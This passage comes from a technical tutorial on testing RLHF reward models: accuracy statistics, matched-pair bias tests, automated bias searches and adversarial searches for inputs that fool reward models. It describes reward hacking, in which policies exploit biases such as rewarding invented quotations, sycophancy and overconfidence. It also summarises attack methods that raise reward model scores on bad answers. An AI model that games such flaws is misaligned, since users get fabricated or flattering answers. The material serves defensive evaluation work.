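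Annotators also disagree more about some qualities than others. Wang and colleagues analyzed two datasets in which several people had labelled each item. In HelpSteer2, where annotators rate answers from 0 to 4, 43% of the answers received helpfulness ratings that differed by at least 2 points. In MultiPref, annotators preferred different answers overall in 46% of the pairs, but they were fully consistent on harmlessness 87% of the time. An accuracy of 80% might therefore be close to the best achievable for helpfulness but poor for harmlessness.

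### Comparing a reward model with its own training data

A team can also test its reward model on its training pairs. This can't measure how well the model generalizes, but it does show which labels the model failed to learn. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAL* with the 160,800 pairs of Anthropic-HH and a small open reward model from OpenAssistant (435 million parameters). They scored every pair with versions of the model from before and after it trained on this dataset.

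The model's agreement with the human labels rose from 57% before training to 74% afterward. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% alignment resistance. It consists of the 18% of pairs that the model ranked against the label both before and after training, and the 8% that it ranked correctly before training but incorrectly afterward. The comparison requires two scoring runs and no new labels.

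To find out why, they used GPT-4 Turbo to mark each text for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness. For 73% of the pairs, the marks favored neither answer. Among the rest, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly all along, but on only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly all along. So on many of the pairs that the reward model kept ranking wrongly, a separately trained model also disagreed with the human label.

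Revel and colleagues conclude that noise in the dataset is partly responsible, and I would give it more weight than they do. If annotators agree only 63% of the time, a perfect model of majority opinion would match between 63% and 75% of the labels. The reward model's 74% is near the top of that range, but it was trained on these same labels, so part of the 74% may be memorization. The two models could also misjudge helpfulness in the same way, and Revel and colleagues warn that some of the feature marks change depending on which language model assigns them.

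The fictional team would benefit from reading roughly a hundred of the training pairs that its reward model still ranks differently from their labels, to see whether the labels or the reward model are more often wrong.

### Calibration

Accuracy counts narrow and wide wins the same, but the size of the score difference matters in training because the policy learns from the scores themselves. A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities implied by its scores match how often it is right. To check this, the team can take all the test pairs whose scores differ by about 2 points and see whether annotators preferred the higher-scoring answer in about 88% of them, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. If the figure is 70%, the reward model is overconfident and will push the policy too hard where the preference is uncertain. When annotators split evenly between two answers, the scores should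 be close.

A rougher check is to drop the pairs on which the reward model is least certain and see whether accuracy rises on the rest. Wang and colleagues tried this with a reward model that produces a range of scores for each answer. Dropping the least certain 30% of decisions raised its accuracy on one set of helpfulness pairs from 80.8% to 88.1%. On tasks with objectively correct answers, the average gain was only 2.8 points. With an ordinary scalar model, the team can use the gap between the two scores as a measure of certainty.

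### Contamination and wrong labels

A reward model may score well on a public benchmark because its developers trained on similar data or kept adjusting the model until its score rose. Malik and colleagues found a hint of this. Scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench tracked each other closely for the 120 reward models they trained themselves, but less closely for other developers' models, possibly because those developers had tuned their models to the first version. RewardBench 2 has been public for over a year, so developers may now be tuning their models to it too. The team's private test set avoids this problem as long as it stays private.

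Wrong labels lower the scores of good reward models. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a reward model that is truly right on 90% of pairs will score 86%, and a perfect one will score 95%. The best model on RM-Bench is 4 points short of a perfect score, and errors in the benchmark may account for some of that gap.

Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a reward model can score higher by making the same errors. If both language models that label RewardBench 2's Factuality answers label the same false claim as true, the benchmark will contain that error unless a spot check catches it. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) criticizes an earlier legal benchmark for relying entirely on language models for its labels, and argues for human verification. When the team rechecks its own labels, it should include pairs that the reward model got right, because correcting only the apparent mistakes can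 only raise the score.

### The fictional team's result

The team's reward model ranks 425 of its 500 test pairs correctly. For an accuracy p measured on n pairs, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.85 and n = 500, the interval is 85% plus or minus 3.1 points, or about 82% to 88%. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, so each should come from a different prompt. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 4,900 pairs.

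A second reward model's score of 87% doesn't show that it is better than the first, which scored 85%. The second score is within the first model's confidence interval, and if the two had been tested on separate sets of 500 examples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.3 points.

If both models scored the same pairs, the team can run a more sensitive test by counting only the pairs that exactly one model got right. Suppose the rival alone was right on 30 pairs and the team's model alone on 20. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the rival's lead is still unconvincing. A split of 12 to 2 would also be a 2-point difference, but equally good models would produce one at least that uneven only about 1% of the time.

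The team then breaks down its 85% by category.

| Category | Pairs | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 200 | 186 | 93% | 89–97% |
| Everyday how-to questions | 140 | 126 | 90% | 85–95% |
| Comparisons and recommendations | 100 | 85 | 85% | 78–92% |
| Visas and other official procedures | 60 | 28 | 47% | 34–59% |

The reward model does no better than chance on prompts about visas and official procedures. This is hard to see in the average accuracy because the category makes up only 12% of the test. If it makes up 30% of the training prompts, the model's overall accuracy on those prompts is about 77%.

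Real reward models are uneven in the same way. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the same language model, using two public preference datasets, Skywork and Tulu. The Skywork model had the higher average on RewardBench 2 (66.7% against 63.5%) and scored 22 points higher on Focus, but it scored 62.9% on Factuality, where the Tulu model scored 74.3%. For an assistant that answers questions about visas, the Tulu model is probably the better choice despite its lower average.

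Sixty pairs are too few to show whether the team's reward model performs at chance on official procedures or tends to score worse answers higher. About 380 pairs would narrow the confidence interval to 5 percentage points either way. In the meantime, the team can read the 32 pairs the model got wrong and look for a trait the overrated answers share, such as a confident tone.

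## Finding features the reward model wrongly prefers

Suppose the team reads the 32 visa and official-procedure pairs that its reward model ranked wrongly and finds that many of the overrated answers sound very confident. They state a fee or deadline without qualification, while the better answers note that it depends on the applicant's nationality. The team now suspects a reward model bias, which is a consistent preference for a feature that people don't want. The 32 pairs can't confirm this, because the overrated answers also differ from the better ones in length, layout and facts, any of which could explain the scores.

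### Matched pairs

To isolate one feature, a tester uses matched pairs, which are two versions of an answer edited to differ, as far as possible, in that feature only. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a procedure that a small team can copy:

1. Choose prompts on which the bias might matter, and sample answers to them.
2. Have a language model rewrite each answer so that it has the feature, changing as little else as possible. If the original already has the feature, make a second version without it.
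3. Score both versions with the reward model and average the differences.
4. Show both versions to a more trusted judge and record how often it prefers the one with the feature, counting a tie as half.

The third step gives the strength of the reward model's preference:

strength = average of [ r(answer with the feature) − r(answer without it) ]

The feature counts as a bias if this average is above zero and the judge prefers the feature less than half the time. The second condition is needed because a good reward model also has strong preferences. For example, it should score a correct visa fee above an invented one, and a trusted judge would agree.

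A simpler method is to sample many answers and compare the average score of those that have the feature with the average score of the rest. OpenAI's check for creature words worked roughly like this. The method doesn't require rewriting any answers, but if answers that sound confident are also correct more often, it can't show which of the two raised their scores. It also fails for rare features, because a tester may have to sample thousands of answers to find a few examples.

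### When an edit changes more than one thing

A language model asked to make an answer about visas sound more confident may also shorten it, correct its grammar or delete a true statement. The reward model could be responding to any of these changes.

Wang and colleagues tell the rewriting model to keep the original's length, style, tone and even its mistakes. They use three rewriting models from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). In their final test, a bias counts only if it shows up clearly with at least two of the three, so one rewriter's habits alone can't produce a finding.

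The researchers also used language models to check the edits. For most features, one model found the intended feature in over 90% of the rewritten answers. The exception was long, multi-sentence bullet points, which it found in only 77%. Another model, shown both versions of an answer, could usually name the feature that differed. These checks are reassuring, but language models share many habits, and the researchers acknowledge that the edits may still change other things.

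Rewriting an answer twice controls for some of the side effects of rewriting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used GPT-4o to produce a baseline answer, a rewrite and a rewrite of the rewrite. If the first rewrite adds a feature and the second removes it, a tester can compare the two rewrites instead of comparing one with the unedited baseline. Both rewrites contain any changes GPT-4o makes to every text it edits, such as tidier punctuation.

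Some features can't be changed without changing another. For example, adding a warning about nationality makes a response longer, and cutting words elsewhere to compensate removes other content. The team can add a third version that replaces the warning with a harmless sentence of the same length. If that sentence changes the score as much as the warning does, the reward model is probably responding to length.

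A language model used as the judge can be wrong as well. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version of an answer with emojis about 87% of the time, a preference they did not find in human data. A tester who relied on GPT-4 Turbo would have concluded that a reward model's preference for emojis was not a bias. The team should therefore have people judge a sample of its matched pairs, perhaps 50, before relying on a language model for the rest.

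### The fictional team's test

The team takes 200 visa prompts and makes a confident and a cautious version of one answer to each. Both versions give the same fee and the same deadline, but only the cautious one mentions that the rules vary. The confident version scores 0.8 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.0. The 95% confidence interval for the average is

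0.8 ± 1.96 · 2.0 / √200 = 0.8 ± 0.28

or 0.52 to 1.08. The judge prefers the confident version 30% of the time (24% to 36% with its own margin of error). The reward model likes a feature that the judge dislikes, so the team has found a bias.

The team can judge the size of the score difference by using the Bradley–Terry formula to convert it into a probability. If two answers would otherwise have equal scores, a lead of 0.8 gives the confident answer a 69% chance of being preferred, rather than 50%.

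The KL penalty would do very little to stop the assistant from dropping its warnings. At β = 0.05, a confident answer could become about nine million times more likely before the penalty cancelled the 0.8 points.

The differences vary widely around the average. If they follow a normal distribution, the reward model still prefers the cautious version in about a third of the pairs. The team should read the pairs at both extremes, because the bias may be concentrated in questions about fees, for example, and nearly absent elsewhere.

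Reward models use different scales, so a bias of 0.8 points on this model may be larger or smaller than a bias of 0.8 points on another. Dividing by the typical spread of scores among answers to the same prompt makes the comparison fairer. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is 0.28 points, so even an average near zero would not have ruled out a bias of 0.2 points.

### Biases worth testing first

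Some biases are so common that a team should test for them even if it has seen no sign of them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for several of these in *One Bias After Another*. One of the models, the 8-billion-parameter, Llama-based version of Skywork-Reward-V2, showed biases even though its accuracy was high enough to lead the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

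To test for length bias, they gave each problem in a set of school mathematics problems a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a wordier version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often at either length. The oldest of the five reward models, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance with the ordinary correct answers but picked the wordy ones at a high rate. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A tester who looks only for a preference for long answers would miss this bias against them.

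Fein and colleagues' results on confidence are close to the team's own problem. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five reward models preferred wrong answers without this hedge to wrong answers with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, needs a more careful test, because deferring to the user is reasonable when the reward model can't identify the correct answer. The researchers kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user offered no opinion, then added the user's suggestion to the prompt. When that suggestion was wrong, the five models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. Ai2's model favoured the user's suggestion 58% of the time when it was wrong and 99.6% of the time when it was right, so the user's opinion strongly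 affects its scores.

The position of the correct option in the list also affected all five models, changing their results by 2% to 28% depending on the model.

The last test checked whether reward models favor the writing styles of particular language models. For each of ten language models, the researchers measured how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the others, then correlated this with the reward across 4,800 answers. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it doesn't come from matched pairs. If one language model writes better answers, a fair reward model will give higher scores to answers in that model's style.

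#### Subtracting a bias

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining. Before a reward model outputs its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. They averaged this list over answers with a feature, subtracted the average over answers without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for the feature. They then removed that direction from every answer's representation:

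h_new = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, nothing is left of h along that direction, and the score can no longer depend on it.

The correction reduced the length and confidence biases, and significantly reduced order effects in three of the models. Applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 sampling, the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

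The right correction strength, α, depends on the model. In one test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether it knew the answer. For an 8-billion-parameter, Qwen-based Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For its Llama-based relative, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 even at α = 1. A team that uses this method needs to rerun its matched pairs after the correction.

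The same treatment did not work for sycophancy. Reducing agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks, apparently because the reward model represents agreement and correctness in overlapping ways.

#### Formatting

To test for formatting bias, Zhang and colleagues sampled answers that contained a format and removed it, making 200 pairs for each of six formats, including bold text, lists, emojis and links. An unbiased reward model should score each version higher about half the time. ArmoRM, which rates several qualities separately before combining them, scored the bold version higher in 98% of pairs and the list version higher in 50.5%.

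OffsetBias, another model in the comparison, is an existing reward model retrained on data meant to remove several biases, none of them about formatting. After retraining, its preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. After correcting one bias, a team should retest for the others.

The paper's most important result is that very little data can create a bias. The researchers removed every example with bold text or lists from a public preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. The model preferred lists in 51% of pairs and bold in 57.5%, which is barely distinguishable from chance with 200 pairs. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had the format. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%, and in a separate run the preference for bold rose to 88%. For lists, 0.14%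 was enough to raise the preference to 71.5%.

The starting dataset had at most about 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. Someone reading a random sample of 500 pairs would expect to see fewer than one of these. Testing the reward model is a much easier way to find such a bias than reading its training data.

The choice of prompts also affects the result. Wang and colleagues tested the Llama-based Skywork model on seven formats and found that it preferred only bold text across 512 varied prompts. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly preferred lists. The fictional team should therefore test formatting separately for each category of prompt.

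### Changes that should make no difference

A matched-pair test requires someone to name the feature first. A broader screen is to alter both answers in a preference pair in the same harmless way and check whether the ranking changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of alteration to the prompts and answers in the original RewardBench. Some imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or speech recognition errors. Others are more artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks on either side of the text or, when the answers are code, adding the comment "bad" after every line of both programs.

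RewardBench's mathematics pairs are flawed because the correct solution always puts its final number in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two layouts cut accuracy from over 95% to 73% in the worst case the paper highlights, so part of the original score must have come from recognizing the layout.

Large and small models lost accuracy, and so did scalar reward models and generative judges. Some fell below chance. Of the seven scalar models, the most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 alterations.

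A paraphrase by a language model can introduce a mistake, in which case a changed ranking may be correct. Mechanical alterations, such as adding spaces around punctuation, don't change whether an answer is correct, so their results are easier to interpret, though a policy is less likely to produce such text.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases of the same answer similar scores. On RewardBench's Chat Hard category, this reduced the average accuracy lost when the pairs were altered from 16.6 points to 8.7, even though most of the alterations were not paraphrases. However, accuracy on the unaltered pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%.

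### Searching for biases nobody suspected

The methods so far all start from a list that a person wrote. No one would have put goblins on such a list, so Wang and colleagues automated the step of guessing which features to test. They tested the same Llama-based Skywork model, which they call Skywork-V2-8B, and looked for general descriptions of what it wrongly prefers rather than individual inputs on which it fails.

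#### Generating hypotheses

The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging, medical advice and requests for help with unethical behaviour. For each topic, one language model generated concrete situations, and another wrote questions a user might ask in those situations. Six open language models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, answered the questions, and the reward model scored their answers.

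A language model then received several answers to the same question, ordered by score, and listed features that were more common at one end of the order. The researchers did not tell it they were looking for reward model biases, because it might then have repeated biases from its training data. They also reversed the scores, so that the answers the reward model had scored highest appeared to be the worst. This encouraged the language model to look for faults in them. The researchers then grouped similar suggestions, which left 64 candidate features per topic.

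#### Evolutionary search

The researchers then ran five rounds of selection. In each round, they made matched pairs for every candidate, measured the reward model's preference, and dropped the weakest candidates. They then ran the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only on the rest because it is the main expense.

The search had two objectives, a high score from the reward model and a low preference from the judge. A candidate is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate does at least as well on both objectives and better on one. Each round before the last kept the 16 candidates on or nearest the frontier, and a language model wrote four variations of each for the next round. The last round kept 10. The search produced 320 candidates per topic, including the original 64.

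The researchers compared this with two shallower searches that also proposed 320 candidates. Five rounds worked better than three, which worked better than one. They ran each version only once, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

#### Validation

If none of the 320 candidates affected the reward model and each had a 5% chance of appearing to, about 16 would still look like real preferences. The researchers therefore retested the final candidates on new prompts, using all three rewriting models and a statistical correction for the number of candidates. They also manually removed duplicates and features that people would not mind.

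This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On another set of unseen prompts, with a stricter threshold, 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The other seven failed this round of validation after passing the previous one.

The 17 included ending a programming answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and telling someone who asked for help with misconduct how people usually get caught. Not all are obviously faults. One was suggesting that someone who believes a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional if the topic is causing them distress, which some people would welcome.

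#### Triple spaces

The strangest candidate came from questions about political events and politicians, where the reward model tended to prefer answers with three spaces between words. The search arrived at it through four descriptions:

| Round | Feature | Mean reward difference | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
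| 2 | Extra spacing between words | 0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | 0.41 | 3% |

This line of features began with a typo in one sampled answer. The reward model correctly penalized the first two features. They probably survived because the judge almost never preferred them, which put them near the frontier. A search that kept only features the reward model favored would have dropped the line before it reached anything interesting.

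The researchers then tested triple spacing on all 20 topics. The reward model preferred it on most of the topics that called for conversational plain text. A policy may never learn to write this way, because it would first have to produce triple spaces by chance, and none of the sampled answers contained them. The bias is still evidence that the reward model's scores can depend on something no labeller would have rewarded.

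#### Invented details

On questions about plausible events that never happened, the search found a more worrying reward model preference for short quotations attributed to an official or an agency. In one example, the original answer said that a change to a video game could not be verified, and the edited answer added a made-up statement from the game's developer.

The researchers suspected that the quotations were a special case of a broader feature. They described it themselves as specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event, and tested that description with matched pairs. Answers with invented details scored 2.52 points higher on average (±0.51), but the judge preferred them only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.52-point lead raises an answer's probability of being preferred from 50% to 93%.

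This would be a serious fault in an assistant that answers questions about visa fees, and it occurred in a reward model at the top of a public leaderboard. The automatic search found only a narrow symptom, and people worked out the general bias behind it.

#### What the search misses

To estimate how many biases the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted some. They used an ordinary reward model as both the biased reward model and the judge. Whenever an answer had a chosen feature, they added a bonus to its score in the first role and subtracted the same amount in the second. They used random noise to represent everything else that affects a score. The planted features were section headings, lists, and openings such as "Sure".

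The language model that generates hypotheses found wrongly preferred features most reliably when many of the sampled answers had the feature and many did not. It often missed features that almost all or almost none of the answers had. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The language model also suggested the right feature when noise nearly hid the bonus, which implies that it was partly guessing. Lists and headings are among the first things anyone would guess, so the test probably overstates the chance of finding an unfamiliar feature. The test also covers only the first step of the search. Later rounds can find features that no sampled answer contained, such as the triple spaces.

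The team could run this search on its own visa prompts and its own assistant's answers. If the search finds nothing, an obvious and widespread bias is less likely, but there may still be undetected biases, as there may be in the 13 topics that produced no candidates in the paper.

### Other automatic searches

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's individual choices. The language model reads a prompt with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer, then lists features that might explain the difference. To check an explanation, the researchers add the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. They then train the language model further, using explanations that pass both checks as preferred examples and the rest as rejected ones.

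The double check is a useful addition to ordinary matched pairs because a feature can raise the score of a poor answer without being the reason a good one won. For one of the three reward models in the study, 36% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both checks, compared with 48% for a trained explainer with only 4 billion parameters. The best results on the other two were 41% and 45%. Even after training, more than half of the explanations failed, so a team should treat each one as a hypothesis to test.

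Once trained, the explainer can process a new pair in a single pass. Wang and colleagues' method needs no training, but it requires a new search for every topic. The explainer describes good reasons for a preference as well as bad ones, so someone still has to pick out the features that have nothing to do with quality.

Generative judges need a different method because many of them compare two answers directly and give no score to average. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts with seven known biases and uses a stronger language model to rewrite the worse answer in each pair so that one of these biases would favor it. If the judge prefers the rewritten answer, the method prompts it to explain its verdict, then to explain that explanation. The stronger model reads the result and identifies any new bias, such as a preference for novel information whether or not it is accurate.

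To validate a new bias, they rewrite the worse answers in JudgeBench to include it and check whether the judge makes more mistakes. They confirmed 14 to 48 biases in each of seven small open models. These biases raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, which is worse than guessing.

These counts are not comparable with the 10 biases in Skywork-V2-8B. Lai and colleagues accept a feature as a bias if the error rate rises at all, so a feature with no real effect would pass about half the time. The average increase in error rate is better evidence than the number of biases, though it is somewhat inflated because it includes only the candidates that raised the error rate. A team using this method should confirm the biases on a second dataset before acting on them.

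Within the Qwen2.5 family, the number of biases fell from 48 at 1.5 billion parameters to 19 at 14 billion. But biases can still mislead stronger judges. The researchers used their method to build a harder version of JudgeBench, and four of five powerful models did no better than chance on it.

### Scoring every one-word answer

All these searches depend on a language model to suggest or write the answers, so they can miss anything the model doesn't generate. When answers are very short, a tester can try every possible one. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used exhaustive token search, which scores every token in a model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

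They applied it to ten leading reward models, all built on Llama or Gemma, the open language models from Meta and Google. Some of the same researchers had earlier compared a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based one to variations of "Love".

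To test whether the pattern was general, the researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They also used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (success, skill, ability) and communion (friendship, family, love). For questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

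The difference already existed in the language models before anyone turned them into reward models. Llama gave relatively higher probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then both models still differed from a third built on Qwen. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

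The reward model's preference for freedom over love matters because nobody chose it, even though it isn't a bias that people would clearly object to. The preference data contained little about the question, so the reward model kept the preference of the language model it was trained from. The same could happen with any subject that the team's preference pairs barely cover, including visas.

One-word answers are a narrow test because an assistant rarely gives them. The earlier study also searched automatically for high-scoring answers of up to nine tokens and found similar patterns, which is some evidence that the preferences extend beyond single words. Still, a reward model's score for "Freedom" is not enough to predict how it will score a page of advice.

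The team can check its reward model for inherited preferences by training a second one on the same pairs, starting from a different language model. Where the two disagree strongly, the preference data probably didn't determine which response should score higher, so those prompts are good candidates for more labels. If the team moves its reward model to a newer base, it should repeat the matched-pair tests even if the preference pairs haven't changed.

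## Searching for inputs that fool the reward model

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both select the answers that the reward model scores highest. An error too rare to affect average accuracy can therefore still decide what the assistant says. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the fictional assistant's answers to visa questions invents a fee, and the reward model always scores such an answer above the others. Best-of-n sampling returns an invented fee whenever at least one of the n drafts contains one. If p is the share of bad answers, this happens with probability

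1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.001, that is 1.6% with 16 drafts, 6.2% with 64 and 63% with 1,000.

This fault would barely change the result of the accuracy test. A test set of 500 pairs contains 1,000 answers, so on average only one would have the fault. Ranking that pair wrongly lowers the measured accuracy by 0.2 points, which is less than the test's margin of error of 3.1 points.

Reinforcement learning can make a fault more common if the reward model gives faulty answers high scores. If the team samples eight answers to each of 31,000 prompts, the policy writes 248,000 answers. A fault that initially appears in 1 in 1,000 answers will appear in about 250 of them, and their high scores lead the algorithm to make similar answers more likely. A fault that initially appears in 1 in a million answers has only about a 22% chance of appearing at all, and the policy can't learn from an answer it never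 writes. It may still learn the fault gradually if answers that partly resemble the faulty one also score well.

An adversarial test looks for these answers on purpose.

### The search problem

Write r for the reward model's score and q for true quality. Given a prompt and an ordinary answer y₀, the tester wants another answer y with

r(y) > r(y₀) and q(y) < q(y₀)

An input fools the reward model if it gets a high score despite being low quality. Raising the score is easy, because the reward model will score any text and the tester can keep changing the text until the score rises. Confirming that the quality is low is harder, because a team with a practical and reliable measure of quality would train the policy on that instead of on a reward model.

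In an early version of the idea, a person judged quality. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method for agents in simulated worlds. It first uses data from random exploration to fit a model of how the world responds to actions, then uses that model to make up trajectories that no agent has followed. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the reward model learns from the labels, and the cycle repeats. An agent starts to pursue the learned reward only once the user is satisfied.

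ReQueST generates some trajectories to maximize predicted reward. If the user labels one of these as bad, the method has found a case of reward hacking before any agent could exploit it. It generates others to minimize predicted reward, to maximize disagreement among several copies of the reward model, or to differ as much as possible from the trajectories already labelled.

In one task, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It started close to the goal in training and close to the trap in the final test. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods collected labels only for states an agent had visited, so they learned nothing about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the task to show this difference. All the labels came from simulated users with access to the true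 reward, so the experiments don't show how well people would label strange trajectories.

### Knowing that an answer is bad

A search may score many thousands of answers, far more than people can read, so later methods use substitutes for a human label.

#### Disagreement between reward models

The method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, called Adv-RM, uses a second reward model. It trains an attack policy by reinforcement learning to maximize

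r_target(answer) − λ · r_second(answer)

The attack policy earns this reward only if the target model scores the answer above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise it gets a much lower reward. The researchers tried values of λ between 8 and 12, so the attack policy earns the most for answers that the second model scores very badly. This weighting matters because two reward models can also score the same good answer differently. With equal weights, the success rate on a strict test fell from 93% to 16%.

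Disagreement is informative only when it is large. Its correlation with a gold reward was almost zero on ordinary answers (−0.05) but strongly negative on the attack policy's answers (−0.70).

They then attacked three leading reward models and asked four people to compare the resulting answers with ordinary ones, without telling them which method had produced each answer. For a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, people confirmed that the attack answer was worse in all 50 cases. They confirmed this in 83% of cases for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for the 340-billion-parameter one. Training a policy against the same reward models for too long succeeded only 18% to 24% of the time.

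The three models had different weaknesses. One overrated answers that repeated the question, another overlooked nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the largest gave high scores to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others, so a team can't rely on a list of failures found in someone else's reward model.

The method misses any error that both reward models make. If the fictional team's labellers preferred confident answers, a second reward model trained on the same pairs will also score those answers highly, and the search will find no disagreement. The second model should be trained on different labels and preferably built from a different base model.

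#### Starting from a bad answer

A tester can avoid collecting a new label by starting from an answer that people have already rejected. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, study reward models together with the models that rank search results, since both score text. For reward models, an attack succeeds if an edited version of a rejected answer outscores the answer people chose over it.

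One study took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 that all its reward models had ranked correctly, which gave it 300 rejected answers to edit. At each step, the search kept the 16 highest-scoring versions of an answer and tried 16 new edits on each, for up to 512 steps. Against a 3-billion-parameter reward model, random errors such as typos and deleted words succeeded 93% of the time. Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients (which estimate how each swap would change the score) succeeded 95% of the time, and replacing words with others that fit the context succeeded 99% of the time.

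This definition of success assumes that editing a bad answer never makes it good. That is reasonable for typos, but a search that replaces words with plausible alternatives could change a wrong visa fee to the right one, and the answer would then deserve its higher score. The 99% success rate may be too high for this reason, so a tester using this method should have people read some of the successful edits.

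Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, write the bad answer from scratch. Their method, REFORM, first trains a language model on preference pairs with the labels reversed, so that it tends to give the kind of answer people reject. At each position, the method takes that model's five most probable next tokens and keeps the one with the highest value of

r(text so far) + α · log p(token)

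The language model keeps the answer bad and readable, while the reward model steers it toward a high score. The method can also run in reverse, using a normally trained language model and choosing tokens that lower the score. This finds good answers that the reward model underrates.

REFORM needs scores for unfinished text, and these can be erratic, as Lambert's half-sentences about walking the dog showed. Pathmanathan and Huang accept them as an approximation because calculating the expected score over every possible ending would be intractable. On two safety datasets, REFORM found underrated good answers more effectively than random edits or prompting a language model to change particular attributes. It had no clear advantage in finding overrated bad answers, the kind that lead to reward hacking. REFORM found more of these bad answers when it considered ten or more tokens at each position,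 but the text became less readable.

#### Judges and human samples

A stronger language model can check the quality of the answers the search finds, but answers that fool the reward model may also fool the stronger model. People confirmed 83% of Adv-RM's attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 3 405B only 24%.

As with matched pairs, people should check a sample of the judge's decisions. The search in *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write deceptive requests for harmful content, along with a harmful and a safe answer to each. Three security researchers reviewed 100 answers from the search and agreed with all of the judge's "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" verdicts.

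Agreement was probably high because refusals are easy to recognize. To recognize invented visa fees, the fictional team's reviewers would need the official fee lists. If they check 100 of the search's reported successes and find that 80 are actually bad, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 72% to 88%. The team should also check some of the answers that the judge cleared, because the failures it misses won't be among the reported successes.

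### Training on the failures

Once a search has found bad answers with high scores, the team can add them to the preference pairs as rejected answers and fit the reward model again. This is called adversarial training.

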